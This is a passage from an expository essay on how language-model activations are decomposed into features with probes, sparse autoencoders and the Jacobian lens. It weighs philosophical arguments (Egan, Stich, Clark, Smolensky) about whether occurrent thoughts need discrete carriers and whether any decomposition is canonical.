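With more dimensions, the first assumption can be enough. Suppose two different lists, each with at most k active features, gave the same activation. Subtracting one list from the other would leave a list with at most 2k non-zero entries and an activation of zero. If no 2k of the directions can cancel each other out, this is impossible, so the activation determines the features and their strengths exactly. Any three directions in a plane can cancel, which is why sparsity alone failed for two active features. In 4,096 dimensions, random directions almost never cancel in groups of 4,096 or fewer, so an activation would determine up to 2,048 active features, however many features are possible.

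This is far more favorable than the earlier estimate for simple dot products, which produced more than a hundred false alarms per real feature when 400 were active. But it assumes perfect precision and unlimited time to search. There are more than 10¹²⁴ ways to choose 25 features from a million, and Bricken and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

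Bricken and colleagues also worried that the most powerful solver available might recover features that the network itself can't access, so they chose a weaker method built much like one of the network's own layers. This worry matters for occurrent thoughts because content that the network can't access would hardly count as something it was thinking.

### Linear probes

The simplest readout starts from a concept a researcher has already chosen. To build a linear probe for "hotel", she collects passages that mention hotels and passages that don't, runs the network on all of them, and records the activation **a** at one layer. She then fits weights **w** and a constant b so that **w** · **a** + b is high for the first group and low for the second. A cruder version sets **w** to the average activation on the hotel passages minus the average on the others. Either way, she tests the probe on new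 passages. If it works on those, a single weighted sum is enough to recover the information.

A probe can avoid some interference because its fitted weights need not match the feature's own direction. In the two-dimensional example, reading "hotel" along its own direction gave ½ instead of 1 whenever "train" was also active. A probe trained on passages that never mention the butler could learn the weights (1, 0.58), which are perpendicular to the "train" direction. It gives exactly 1 for "hotel", with or without "train", and 0 for "train" alone. But if "butler" later appears with "hotel", the reading drops to 0 and the probe misses "hotel".

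An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggests that two readouts can track two contents in the same activation. They gave the model a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. One readout, the Jacobian lens, showed "python" much more strongly than before, but the other, a probe for real Python code, hardly moved. They repeated this with verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, using 24 texts for each of the four properties. The instruction left the probes within about one standard deviation of their baseline, while texts that really had the property moved them by three to six standard deviations. So the activation seems to have carried both what the text was and what the model was told to imagine, and the second could change while the first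 stayed the same, as separable contents require. Gurnee and colleagues had removed from each probe the part that the Jacobian lens also picks up, which made it easier for the two readouts to give different results but did not guarantee that they would.

Gurnee and colleagues also point out that probes are correlational, so a probe may recover information that the model encodes but never uses. And a probe can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for.

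### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns the list of features from the activations themselves. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation **x** and computes a strength for every item in a large dictionary, and the decoder tries to rebuild **x** from those strengths:

**f** = ReLU(W₁**x** + **b**₁)

**x̂** = W₂**f** + **b**₂

Each row of W₁ is in effect a probe for one item, and the ReLU makes sure that no strength is negative. Each column of W₂ is that item's direction, so the decoder simply adds up directions in the amounts that the encoder has chosen. The dictionary has many more items than **x** has entries. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce a loss with two terms:

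loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty proportional to the total strength of the items used, and λ sets its weight. Without this penalty, an SAE could rebuild activations by using thousands of items at once, and the individual items would probably mean nothing.

Suppose the dictionary is "hotel", "train" and "butler" and the activation is again (½, 0.87), which has length 1. The strengths (1, 1, 0) rebuild it perfectly with a penalty of 2λ. The strengths (2, 2, 1) also rebuild it perfectly, but their penalty is 5λ. Setting every strength to zero avoids the penalty but leaves an error of 1. The correct list, (1, 1, 0), therefore has the lowest total of error and penalty among the three as long as λ is below ½. But the penalty also favors strengths that are too low. At λ =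 0.1, the list with the lowest total is (0.9, 0.9, 0).

Later designs avoid this shrinkage by penalizing the number of active features, regardless of their strengths, or by fixing that number in advance. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest encoder outputs and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs keep an output only if it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each feature. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, explain that both designs make it easier to separate which features are active from how strong they are.

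*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes applying a trained SAE to a new activation as a sparse recovery problem, which is the compressed-sensing problem with a learned list of feature directions. An SAE solves it only approximately, because its encoder performs only one step, a round of dot products followed by a ReLU. Even in the two-dimensional example, no encoder weights give "hotel" a strength of exactly 1 whenever it is present, whether alone or with either of the other features, and 0 whenever it is absent, although the activation contains the information needed to distinguish these cases.

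### What the dictionaries contained

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a small transformer with one layer of 512 hidden neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items, and studied one with 4,096 items most closely. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Examining the neurons one at a time would therefore have missed this feature, although a weighted sum of them picks it out well.

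To check how much the dictionary left out, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and had the model predict text. The 4,096-item dictionary preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and a 131,072-item dictionary preserved 94.5%.

It was unclear in 2023 whether this would work on a large model. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, according to *Mono Semanticity in Claude 3 Sonnet*, a reader's notes on their study. The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It became active when the bridge was mentioned in different languages or shown in a picture, and it reached its highest strengths only when the bridge was actually there. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* uses this example to argue that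 features resemble concepts, since a concept should unite different presentations of the same thing. The argument also requires that the feature affect what the model does.

By 2026, SAEs had become standard tools. McDougall and colleagues trained them on every layer of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, using dictionaries of 16,000 to about a million items and aiming for 10 to 150 active at a time. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a dictionary of 262,000 items with 30 to 60 active for most purposes. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models with dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 items and either 50 or 100 active. If the directions were random, 100 active features in the 5,120 dimensions of the widest of these Qwen models would produce a typical interference error of 0.14, small enough for simple readouts to identify most active features, but with some false alarms.

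McDougall and colleagues also tested whether the features meant anything. They gave a language model passages that activated a feature and passages that didn't, and had it write an explanation of the feature and then use the explanation to sort new passages. Features that were active less often tended to score better. Using larger dictionaries and allowing more features to be active at once improved the reconstructions but had little effect on the scores.

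The reconstructions are good but incomplete. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a 16,000-feature dictionary for layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B (counting from 0) explained 77% of the variance in the activations with about 38 features active. A version with 76 active explained only 81%. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that going from 80 to 160 active features in Qwen3-1.7B made little difference to the variance explained, but it generally helped the model predict text from the reconstructions. This suggests that some features affect the model's predictions more than their share of the variance would indicate.

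Depth matters much more. On the prompts used in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), SAEs for Gemma-2-2B left 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53% at layer 22. The case for discrete parts is therefore much stronger for some layers than for others.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read out the concepts a model is in a position to talk about, whether or not it is about to mention them. The lens is based on how an activation tends to affect later outputs.

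The first step is to ask how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t would alter the residual stream at the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. The answer is a Jacobian, a table of rates of change with a row for each entry of the final vector and a column for each entry of the earlier one. Any single Jacobian depends heavily on the text. If the model is writing about a hotel and has been told not to name it, for instance, the word's usual effect on the output may not show. The second step is therefore to average over many contexts:

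J(ℓ) = average of ∂**h**(final, t′) / ∂**h**(ℓ, t)

Here **h** is the residual stream, and the average runs over a thousand prompts, all positions t in them, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The result is one matrix per layer. The third step applies the model's output head, U, to get a score for every token:

lens(**h**) = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ)**h**))

The norm function rescales the vector as the model normally does, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In practice, one reads the most probable tokens. Each row of the product UJ(ℓ) is a direction tied to one token, called a J-lens vector. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of the activation with that token's J-lens vector. The J-lens is therefore a large set of linear readouts that required no training on labelled examples.

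In one test, the model had to copy out a sentence about an old painting while silently computing 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens's top readouts included "arithmetic" in the earlier layers where the lens works, then "nine", and later "seven". None of these words were in the text the model was writing. Gurnee and colleagues also assembled six sets of prompts on which the model needs an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On all six, the J-lens recovered these concepts more often than two older methods did. One of them, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from earlier layers, and it tended to return the answer instead of the intermediate concept.

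A ranked list of words is not yet a decomposition, because related words can all score highly on account of one underlying content. There are also more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so an activation can be written as a sum of them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues deal with this using the same two assumptions that rescued (1, 1, 0). They define the J-space as the set of all points that can be written as

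c₁**v**₁ + c₂**v**₂ + c₃**v**₃ + …

where the **v**s are J-lens vectors, no coefficient is negative, and at most k of them are above zero. They usually set k to 25 or less. An activation's J-space component is the point in this set closest to it, which they approximate with an algorithm that looks for a small set of vectors whose sum comes close to the activation. The component never accounts for more than about 10% of the variance, so even a perfect reading of it would leave out most of what the model represents.

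### Whether the parts are found or imposed

All three methods would tend to produce discrete-looking results even if activations had no discrete parts. A probe for "hotel" tests for that concept because a researcher chose it. SAEs produce short lists of features because their designers penalise long ones. *Qwen-Scope* sets the number of active features to 50 or 100, so that number doesn't measure how many features the Qwen models use. The J-lens can only output single tokens, so it splits "prompt injection" into two words and shows "blackmail" as "black".

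*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simple case in which the sparsity assumption would mislead. In this case, an activation consists of one stable direction plus variation spread thinly over many others. If the stable part has length 1 and the rest also has length 1 but is spread over 100 directions, each of those directions has a strength of about 0.1. An SAE that keeps only the largest strength would keep the stable direction and discard the rest. The result would look like one clean feature, even though the discarded part made up half of the activation's squared length.

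A defender can reply that a false assumption would be detectable because it would produce bad reconstructions and bad predictions. In this case, the SAE's reconstruction would miss half of the squared length. Real SAEs do much better than they could on activations with no structure. By a rough calculation, the best 38 out of 16,000 random directions would explain only about 15% of a randomly oriented activation in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, whereas the trained dictionary explains 77% of real activations. But this is weak evidence for discrete parts, because activations that varied smoothly along a few dozen dimensions would also be easy to reconstruct.

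Predicting a feature's effect on the model's output is a harder test to pass by accident, and it is an independent check because an SAE is not usually trained on what the rest of the network does with an activation. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script, as expected if the feature represents that script. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and a new SAE trained on its activations found an Arabic feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the first. This agreement would be surprising if the features were arbitrary products of the method, but it could partly reflect the data, since both networks learned from the same text.

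Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their trained transformer and ran the method again to separate the network's contribution from the data's. Most of the richer features disappeared. The only remaining features they could interpret were the many that each responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The loss of the richer features supports the defender. But the survival of the single-token ones shows that an SAE can find discrete features even in a network that has learned nothing, probably because its input already comes in discrete tokens. Finding a discrete feature is therefore weak evidence by itself. The evidence is better when the feature unites many different inputs, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does, and has the expected effects.

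The J-lens's assumption about vocabulary looks like the least serious of the three, because Gurnee and colleagues relaxed it. They built a variant that covers about 12,700 common words, including many that span several tokens. For each word, they averaged the activations at the end of passages that the word would naturally complete, then corrected for what all such passages have in common. Where the J-lens showed only the fragment "phot", the variant showed "photosynthesis". The variant did about as well on four-token words as on single-token words, whereas the J-lens did much worse on the longer ones. In this case, the J-lens produced the fragments, and the model seems to have represented the whole word.

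The sparsity assumption is harder to defend, because SAEs leave so much unexplained in some layers. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features, so that each further gain in accuracy requires adding more features than the last. If that is right, the missing 53% at layer 22 may consist of discrete features that nobody has listed yet. It may also be thinly spread variation, which no list of separate features would describe well. The error would be the same size either way, so a defender needs to show that larger dictionaries keep reducing it and that the features they add are still meaningful.

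## The case that thoughts need no discrete carrier

Some philosophers would say that the missing 53% at layer 22, whatever it consists of, has no bearing on whether the model has definite thoughts. They argue that people who say someone is thinking that it has started to rain make no claim about the thought's carrier, the physical state that bears its content. If so, neither shared weights nor superposed activations could prove such a statement false.

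### What common sense leaves open

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, grants that common sense treats beliefs as inner causes and is committed to something like propositional modularity. She denies that a belief must therefore correspond to a discrete piece of the network. Ramsey and colleagues inferred that if no part of the network is a given belief, that belief played no causal role. Egan finds no argument for that step, and a pattern spread over every unit can still have effects.

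She then supposes, for the sake of argument, that the complicated states that realise beliefs do not appear in the laws of connectionist theory. Even then, she argues, beliefs could be causes, because structures that matter in one science often don't matter in another. Geneticists can say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia even if the chemical structure that makes up the gene has no special significance in biochemistry. The example is awkward because the gene is a particular stretch of DNA, and by the late 1950s biochemists had traced the disease to one changed amino acid in haemoglobin. A parliamentary majority fits her point better, since a government's majority of twelve can explain why a bill passed although no particular twelve members are the majority.

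Egan draws her evidence about common sense from psychology. By the age of six or seven, children can explain what people do by what they believe and want, and she knows of no evidence that they have any opinion about how beliefs are realised. Adults largely agree on who believes what, without sharing a view of what beliefs are made of. This shows that people have no explicit theory of carriers. It is weaker evidence that their judgements about particular cases don't commit them to any view of carriers, and the studies she describes did not ask about cases like Clouseau's. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, complains that philosophers on all sides, himself included, have made claims about what ordinary people think without doing the empirical work.

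Egan's view still rules out some cases. If a robot behaved exactly like a person only because Martian scientists were moving its limbs and mouth by remote control, Egan says, its behaviour would not come from beliefs and desires of its own. Common sense therefore requires inner causes, but not ones with any particular structure.

In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan presents a similar case as a dilemma. If propositional modularity means only that something in the head implements beliefs, common sense may well be committed to it, but no discovery about networks could refute it. If it means that the machinery itself has discrete and meaningful parts, discoveries about networks could refute it, but nobody has shown that common sense is committed to it.

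Bogdan doubts that introspection shows occurrent thoughts to have discrete carriers. When he lets his mind wander, he notices half-formed ideas that memories and sensations keep interrupting. He jokes that if this were evidence about the mind's architecture, "connectionism would win hands down". His thoughts seem to have a sentence-like structure when he puts them into words, but then he may only be observing the words.

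We also can't infer the parts of a mind from the sentences that describe it. We can describe the same glance by saying that a woman saw a boat, saw it approaching, or saw that it was approaching, but nobody expects her visual system to contain a separate part for each description. Egan makes a related point about forgetting. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something, so even in the common-sense view, beliefs don't come and go strictly one at a time.

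### What makes it true that a system is thinking that p

If no separable part of an activation is the thought that the hotel is closed, something else must make it true that the system is thinking this now. For Egan, it is the current pattern of activation over the hidden units. She expects learning history and connection strengths to explain standing beliefs. But a whole pattern may make it true that the system is thinking several things at once, so her answer needs an account of what a system is thinking when it has a given pattern.

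In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed that the variables in connectionist models correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. In an example that Egan discusses, the patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar have a family resemblance but share no identical sub-pattern for coffee. Stich responded in *From connectionism to eliminativism* that if such models succeeded across most of psychology, common-sense psychology would turn out to be false. Smolensky later defended belief predicates, expressions such as "believes that dogs have fur", arguing that they can pick out real regularities in a network.

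Network A shows how states can form a real group without having a part in common. With the usual logistic function, its output is above 0.9 exactly when the weighted sum of the four hidden activations, plus the bias, is above about 2.2. The hidden patterns that meet this condition are those on one side of a flat boundary in the four-dimensional activation space. The pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) is on that side, and so are the patterns for the other nine true propositions. These patterns needn't have the same value in any entry, but their position on that side explains why the network classifies all ten propositions as true.

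A particular thought could correspond to a smaller region in the same way. A linear probe separates activations with a flat boundary, but a region can have any shape, so on this view a thought could be real even if no single weighted sum detected it. Regions can also overlap, so one activation state could correspond to several thoughts. A ship can be in a storm and in French waters at the same time, though its position has no separate component for each. Being in the storm still explains why the ship is rolling, and being in French waters explains why French customs officers have come aboard.

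Stich and the philosopher Ted Warfield wrote a joint paper answering Smolensky and Andy Clark, who also defended the view that networks can have beliefs. Stich cites that paper for a doubt about the whole debate, which is whether the existence of beliefs depends at all on what ordinary people think about them. Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* explains the doubt. Suppose common sense is wrong that beliefs are discrete. Concluding that there are no beliefs would still require a theory of when a word from a mistaken theory refers to something, and Stich now thinks that no such theory is correct for cases like this one. He withdraws the reply that he, Ramsey and Garon had made to Lycan, and suspects that "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false. If he is right, neither finding regions in activation space nor failing to find discrete parts would settle whether thoughts exist.

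In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark holds that to say what people believe is to place them in a web of possible actions and responses, which may have many different inner causes. Recognising a mine, for instance, may involve many small networks, none of which represents anything as familiar as a mine. On this view, the only carrier of the belief may be the whole organism in its surroundings.

This fits standing beliefs better than occurrent thoughts. Someone who knows that Paris is in France can do much the same things with that knowledge whether or not Paris is on their mind. A defender could say that an occurrent thought changes which responses come most readily. One could measure this in a language model by restarting it a thousand times from the same point in a text and counting how often it brings up the hotel unasked. But Gurnee and colleagues had a model silently work out 3² − 2 while it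 copied a sentence about a painting. If restarted, that model would mostly go on copying. Its arithmetic was apparent in its activations before it made any difference to the text.

### Which thought moved Clouseau

Overlapping regions create a further problem when both favour the same outcome. Suppose a gale warning and a fog warning both cover a ship's position, and either would be enough to send the captain back to port. We can't tell from the ship's position which warning the captain acted on, though there may well be a fact about it, since the captain may have heard only the fog warning. Clouseau's thoughts about the hotel and the train raise the same problem. Anyone who thinks that thoughts need no discrete carriers has to explain what makes it true that he acted on one and not the other, or deny that anything does.

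Clark's earlier proposal, which he called "dog-legged realism", was meant to supply the missing fact. According to Stich, it has two stages. The first is to check that a creature can have beliefs at all, which for Clark requires a grasp of the relevant concepts and a conscious mental life. The second is to ask what would have happened without a given belief. For example, someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. The test therefore counts the first belief as a cause of the call and the second as irrelevant, without requiring anyone to find either belief in the network.

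Stich replies with the example of Clouseau. Suppose the belief about the train led him to conclude that the butler was lying, while the belief about the hotel stayed in long-term memory. Without the belief about the train, he might well have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test then implies that the belief about the train was not a cause, although it was. Stich adds that people often have several beliefs that would each lead them to the same conclusion.

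For occurrent thoughts, one can answer this version of the case by allowing less time. If the thought about the train disappeared at the moment of inference, Clouseau would need at least a moment to remember the hotel, and until then he would have no conclusion. But this doesn't help if he has both thoughts in mind and only one leads him to the conclusion. Without it, the other may lead him there just as quickly.

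It is also unclear what removing a thought would mean. Suppose "hotel" and "train" have the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). An activation of (1.42, 0) then carries both at strength 1, and subtracting the train direction leaves (0.71, 0.71), which is "hotel" alone. But if thinking about the train only means being somewhere in a region, an activation can leave that region in many ways, and some of them also take it out of the hotel region. Whether Clouseau would still have suspected the butler depends on which of these changes we imagine. Clark used counterfactuals so that beliefs could be causes without being separate states, but for activations the counterfactual test gives its clearest answers when the states are separate.

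Patterns in behaviour may do better. Clouseau might telephone the railway and not the hotel, or drop his suspicion on hearing that the train was running after all. This is good evidence about which thought moved him, but it is less convincing as an account of what it is for that thought to have moved him. People can be wrong about their own reasons, and what would change Clouseau's mind now may differ from what convinced him earlier. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts anything as a believer if its behaviour can be reliably predicted by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, so he could reply that there is no further fact. Egan can't easily say this, because of her robot. If inner causes matter to whether something has beliefs at all, it would be odd if they didn't matter to which belief produced an action.

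Egan describes occurrent beliefs as those that are causally efficacious in a particular episode. By that definition, a thought that merely accompanies an action isn't occurrent, but the definition doesn't explain what makes the thought causally inactive.

The remaining option is to give up the distinction. In the later book that Stich reviewed in 1994, Clark rejects the idea that common sense must treat beliefs as "straightforwardly causally potent". Bogdan likewise suggests that the causal roles people assign to beliefs may not be meant to follow actual causal paths in the mind. The drawback is that people care a great deal about which motive was at work. If someone who wants both to help the poor and to get a tax deduction makes a donation, their friends may want to know which desire led to it. Egan herself points out that courts ask whether a defendant's own intentions caused the act,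 and would not convict someone of murder if a hypnotist's suggestion had actually caused the killing.

A partial retreat is more plausible. Ramsey and colleagues claim only that there is typically a fact about which belief acted, which allows exceptions. When a bill passes by twelve votes, it makes little sense to ask which of the votes in favour passed it, but absent members clearly did not. Two active thoughts that favour the same conclusion may be like two members who both voted for the bill. The comparison fails if later layers respond to only one of the thoughts, which causal experiments can test. So facts about how a network works can bear on which thought acted, even if common sense implies nothing about those facts.

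### How philosophers of language models divide

The same disagreement has returned in debates about chatbots. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein contrast interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain sufficiently complex behaviour, with representationalists, who also require an internal state that represents what the system believes or desires and has the right effects. Superposition doesn't directly threaten interpretationism, but it could threaten representationalism if it prevented any state from having those effects.

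Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. Their most serious worry is instability, since a small change in the wording of a prompt can lead to very different behaviour. They suggest that each conversation may involve a different agent, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation. Instability seems a bigger problem for standing beliefs than for occurrent thoughts, which can end within a sentence.

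Goldstein and Levinstein also place occurrent representations in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a belief must be able to change in response to strong contrary evidence. During a conversation, evidence from the user can change a chatbot's activations but not its weights. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that, on Helton's view, a language model could have occurrent beliefs without any standing ones.

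*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) surveys a wider range of positions, from the view that ascribing beliefs to language models is a category error to full realism. Cappelen and Dever, at the realist end, argue that people are justified in saying that a chatbot answered their question, and that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so nobody has to look inside the model to know that it has them. Their position is probably the closest current one to Egan's and Bogdan's, but it is better suited to showing that a model has some beliefs than to showing which of them led to a given answer.

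Others do want to examine a model's internal states. David Chalmers proposes searching models for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that resemble beliefs and desires without having every feature of the human versions. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like state to be accurate and coherent, to be readable by the same method across different topics, and to guide the model's output. None of these conditions requires the state to be discrete, but current methods already have trouble finding states that meet them. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had learned to tell true statements from false ones, the probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements.

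Millière and Buckner describe two conditions for an activation pattern to represent something: it must carry information about that thing, and the model must use the information. Neither condition requires a separate carrier for each content. But to check whether the model uses a piece of information, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, researchers remove it and leave the rest intact. They can do this only to the extent that the information is separable from the rest of the activation.

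## Whether an activation has one correct decomposition

Removing one piece of information from an activation while leaving the rest intact makes sense only if the activation divides into pieces in a definite way. Suppose a ship is 3 miles east and 4 miles north of a harbour. One navigator reports those two distances. Another, using a chart with its grid tilted by 45 degrees, reports 4.95 miles north-east and 0.71 miles north-west. All four distances are correct, but a ship that sailed all four from the harbour would end up twice as far away, so they can't all be parts that add up to the ship's position.

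Likewise, two different lists of thoughts can both be right if a thought only has to be readable from an activation, but they may conflict if a thought has to be one of the parts that make up the activation. Separability seems to require parts, because Henry was supposed to be able to lose his belief about the keys while everything else stayed the same, and what counts as "everything else" depends on the grid. Removing the first navigator's eastward leg leaves the ship 4 miles due north of the harbour, while removing the second navigator's north-east leg leaves it 0.71 miles to the north-west. If two decompositions of an activation are equally good and list different parts, there may be no fact about which thoughts it contains.

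### Larger dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it breaks down into smaller ones). The paper compares eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B. Researchers already knew about feature splitting, in which one feature of a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, had found one feature for base64 (a way of writing data as ordinary characters) that split into three in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded text. If splitting were the only difference, a large dictionary would be a finer version of a small one.

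To test this, Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so they must have carried information it lacked. Others made the reconstructions worse because they added information that the smaller SAE already represented, so it was counted twice. They measured the resemblance between features by cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions of length 1. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had a similarity of only about 0.3.

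Some features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in a smaller one, so features had merged as well as split. Leask and colleagues explain this with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, such as "blue" and "square". A large one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Both dictionaries can reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the second. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, using both at a strength of 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ. Their sum has a length of 1.41, so a single "blue square" feature in the same direction needs a strength of 1.41 and incurs a penalty of 1.41λ. An SAE with enough room will therefore tend to learn the combinations even if the network does nothing special with blue squares.

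To test whether real features were combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary, expressing each direction as a sum of about four items from a list of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein was split into items for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the components explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may include something specific to him that no mixture of scientist, German and celebrity would capture.

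Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives the canonical list, and they advise researchers to pick whichever size suits the task. They didn't test dictionaries with millions of features, though there is no obvious reason why the penalty would stop favouring combinations at that size. Under both imaginary dictionaries, the network is representing a blue square. The dictionaries differ in whether that is one thing or two, and in what can be removed, since the nine-feature dictionary has no item that means just "square".

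### General features that go silent

Absorption is a more serious fault, because it makes a list of active features an inaccurate record of what the model is representing. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that responds to most tokens beginning with S. It doesn't respond to "short", although the model can spell "short" and a linear probe detects the word's initial S. A second feature, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, is active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the first feature's. But it is about five times as strong on "short" as the first feature usually is, so it contributes about as much of the initial-S direction as the first feature usually does.

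Chanin and colleagues tested whether this contribution mattered by removing the "short" feature, which greatly reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. When they removed only the part of the feature outside the probe's direction, the effect was no longer significant.

The same arithmetic that produced "blue square" causes absorption. The word "short" always starts with S, so using one merged feature is sparser than using two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the problem with four artificial features whose directions they had chosen. When the four occurred independently, an SAE recovered all of them. When the second occurred only alongside the first, the SAE's version of the first switched off whenever the second was present, and its version of the second pointed along the sum of both directions. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model SAE they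 tested, including hundreds released by other researchers, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

This shows that an SAE's list of features can be false, but not that there is no true list. The probe and the removal experiment both indicate that the model was representing the initial S of "short". But the activations alone couldn't have shown which description was right. In the artificial case, "the first feature, sometimes joined by the second" and "either the first feature or a merged one, never both" describe exactly the same activations. The first description is better for Gemma because the model uses the same direction to spell "short" as to spell other words that start with S.

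### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same network with the same data in the same order, varying only the random initialization. They took two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on one layer of the small open model Pythia 160M, and paired their features to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. Across nine runs, about 35% of a typical run's features had no match in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

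A threshold of 0.7 is fairly strict. By a rough calculation, the best match among 32,768 random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.15, so a pair at 0.5 fails the test even though its features are clearly related. But some features had no real counterpart. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it was good enough to predict where it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to stray characters inside longer words, so the second run had apparently missed a real feature.

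*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports more encouraging results. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, and estimated how often each feature reappears. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used other models and larger dictionaries and required the encoder directions to match too. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

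The stable features also contribute more to reconstruction and next-token prediction. When Gerasimov and colleagues hid a set of stable features, both got clearly worse. Hiding four times as many unstable features, to make up for their being active less often, changed little. The unstable features tended to track superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions for unstable features and 32% for stable ones.

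The unstable features of different runs also tend to occupy the same region of activation space, even when no two of them match. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 had directions spread through the whole space and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every random start. In the plane, each SAE settled on its own set of directions for representing the same points, as one would expect, because many different sums of directions in a plane give the same point.

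It is uncertain how far this explains the real features. In GPT-2, the unstable features fill a region whose effective dimension is about 60% that of the whole space, and two regions that large would overlap a good deal by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

### Features in untrained networks

Some of the apparent order might come from the method or the text rather than from what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote explanations of 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored how well each explanation identified the tokens that activated its feature. The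 scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, and the gap was wider in the smaller models. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, which destroyed the structure of the text.

In trained models, however, features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, whereas features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens, much like those that survived when Bricken and colleagues shuffled their transformer's weights. Heap and colleagues claim only that good explanation scores don't prove that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones.

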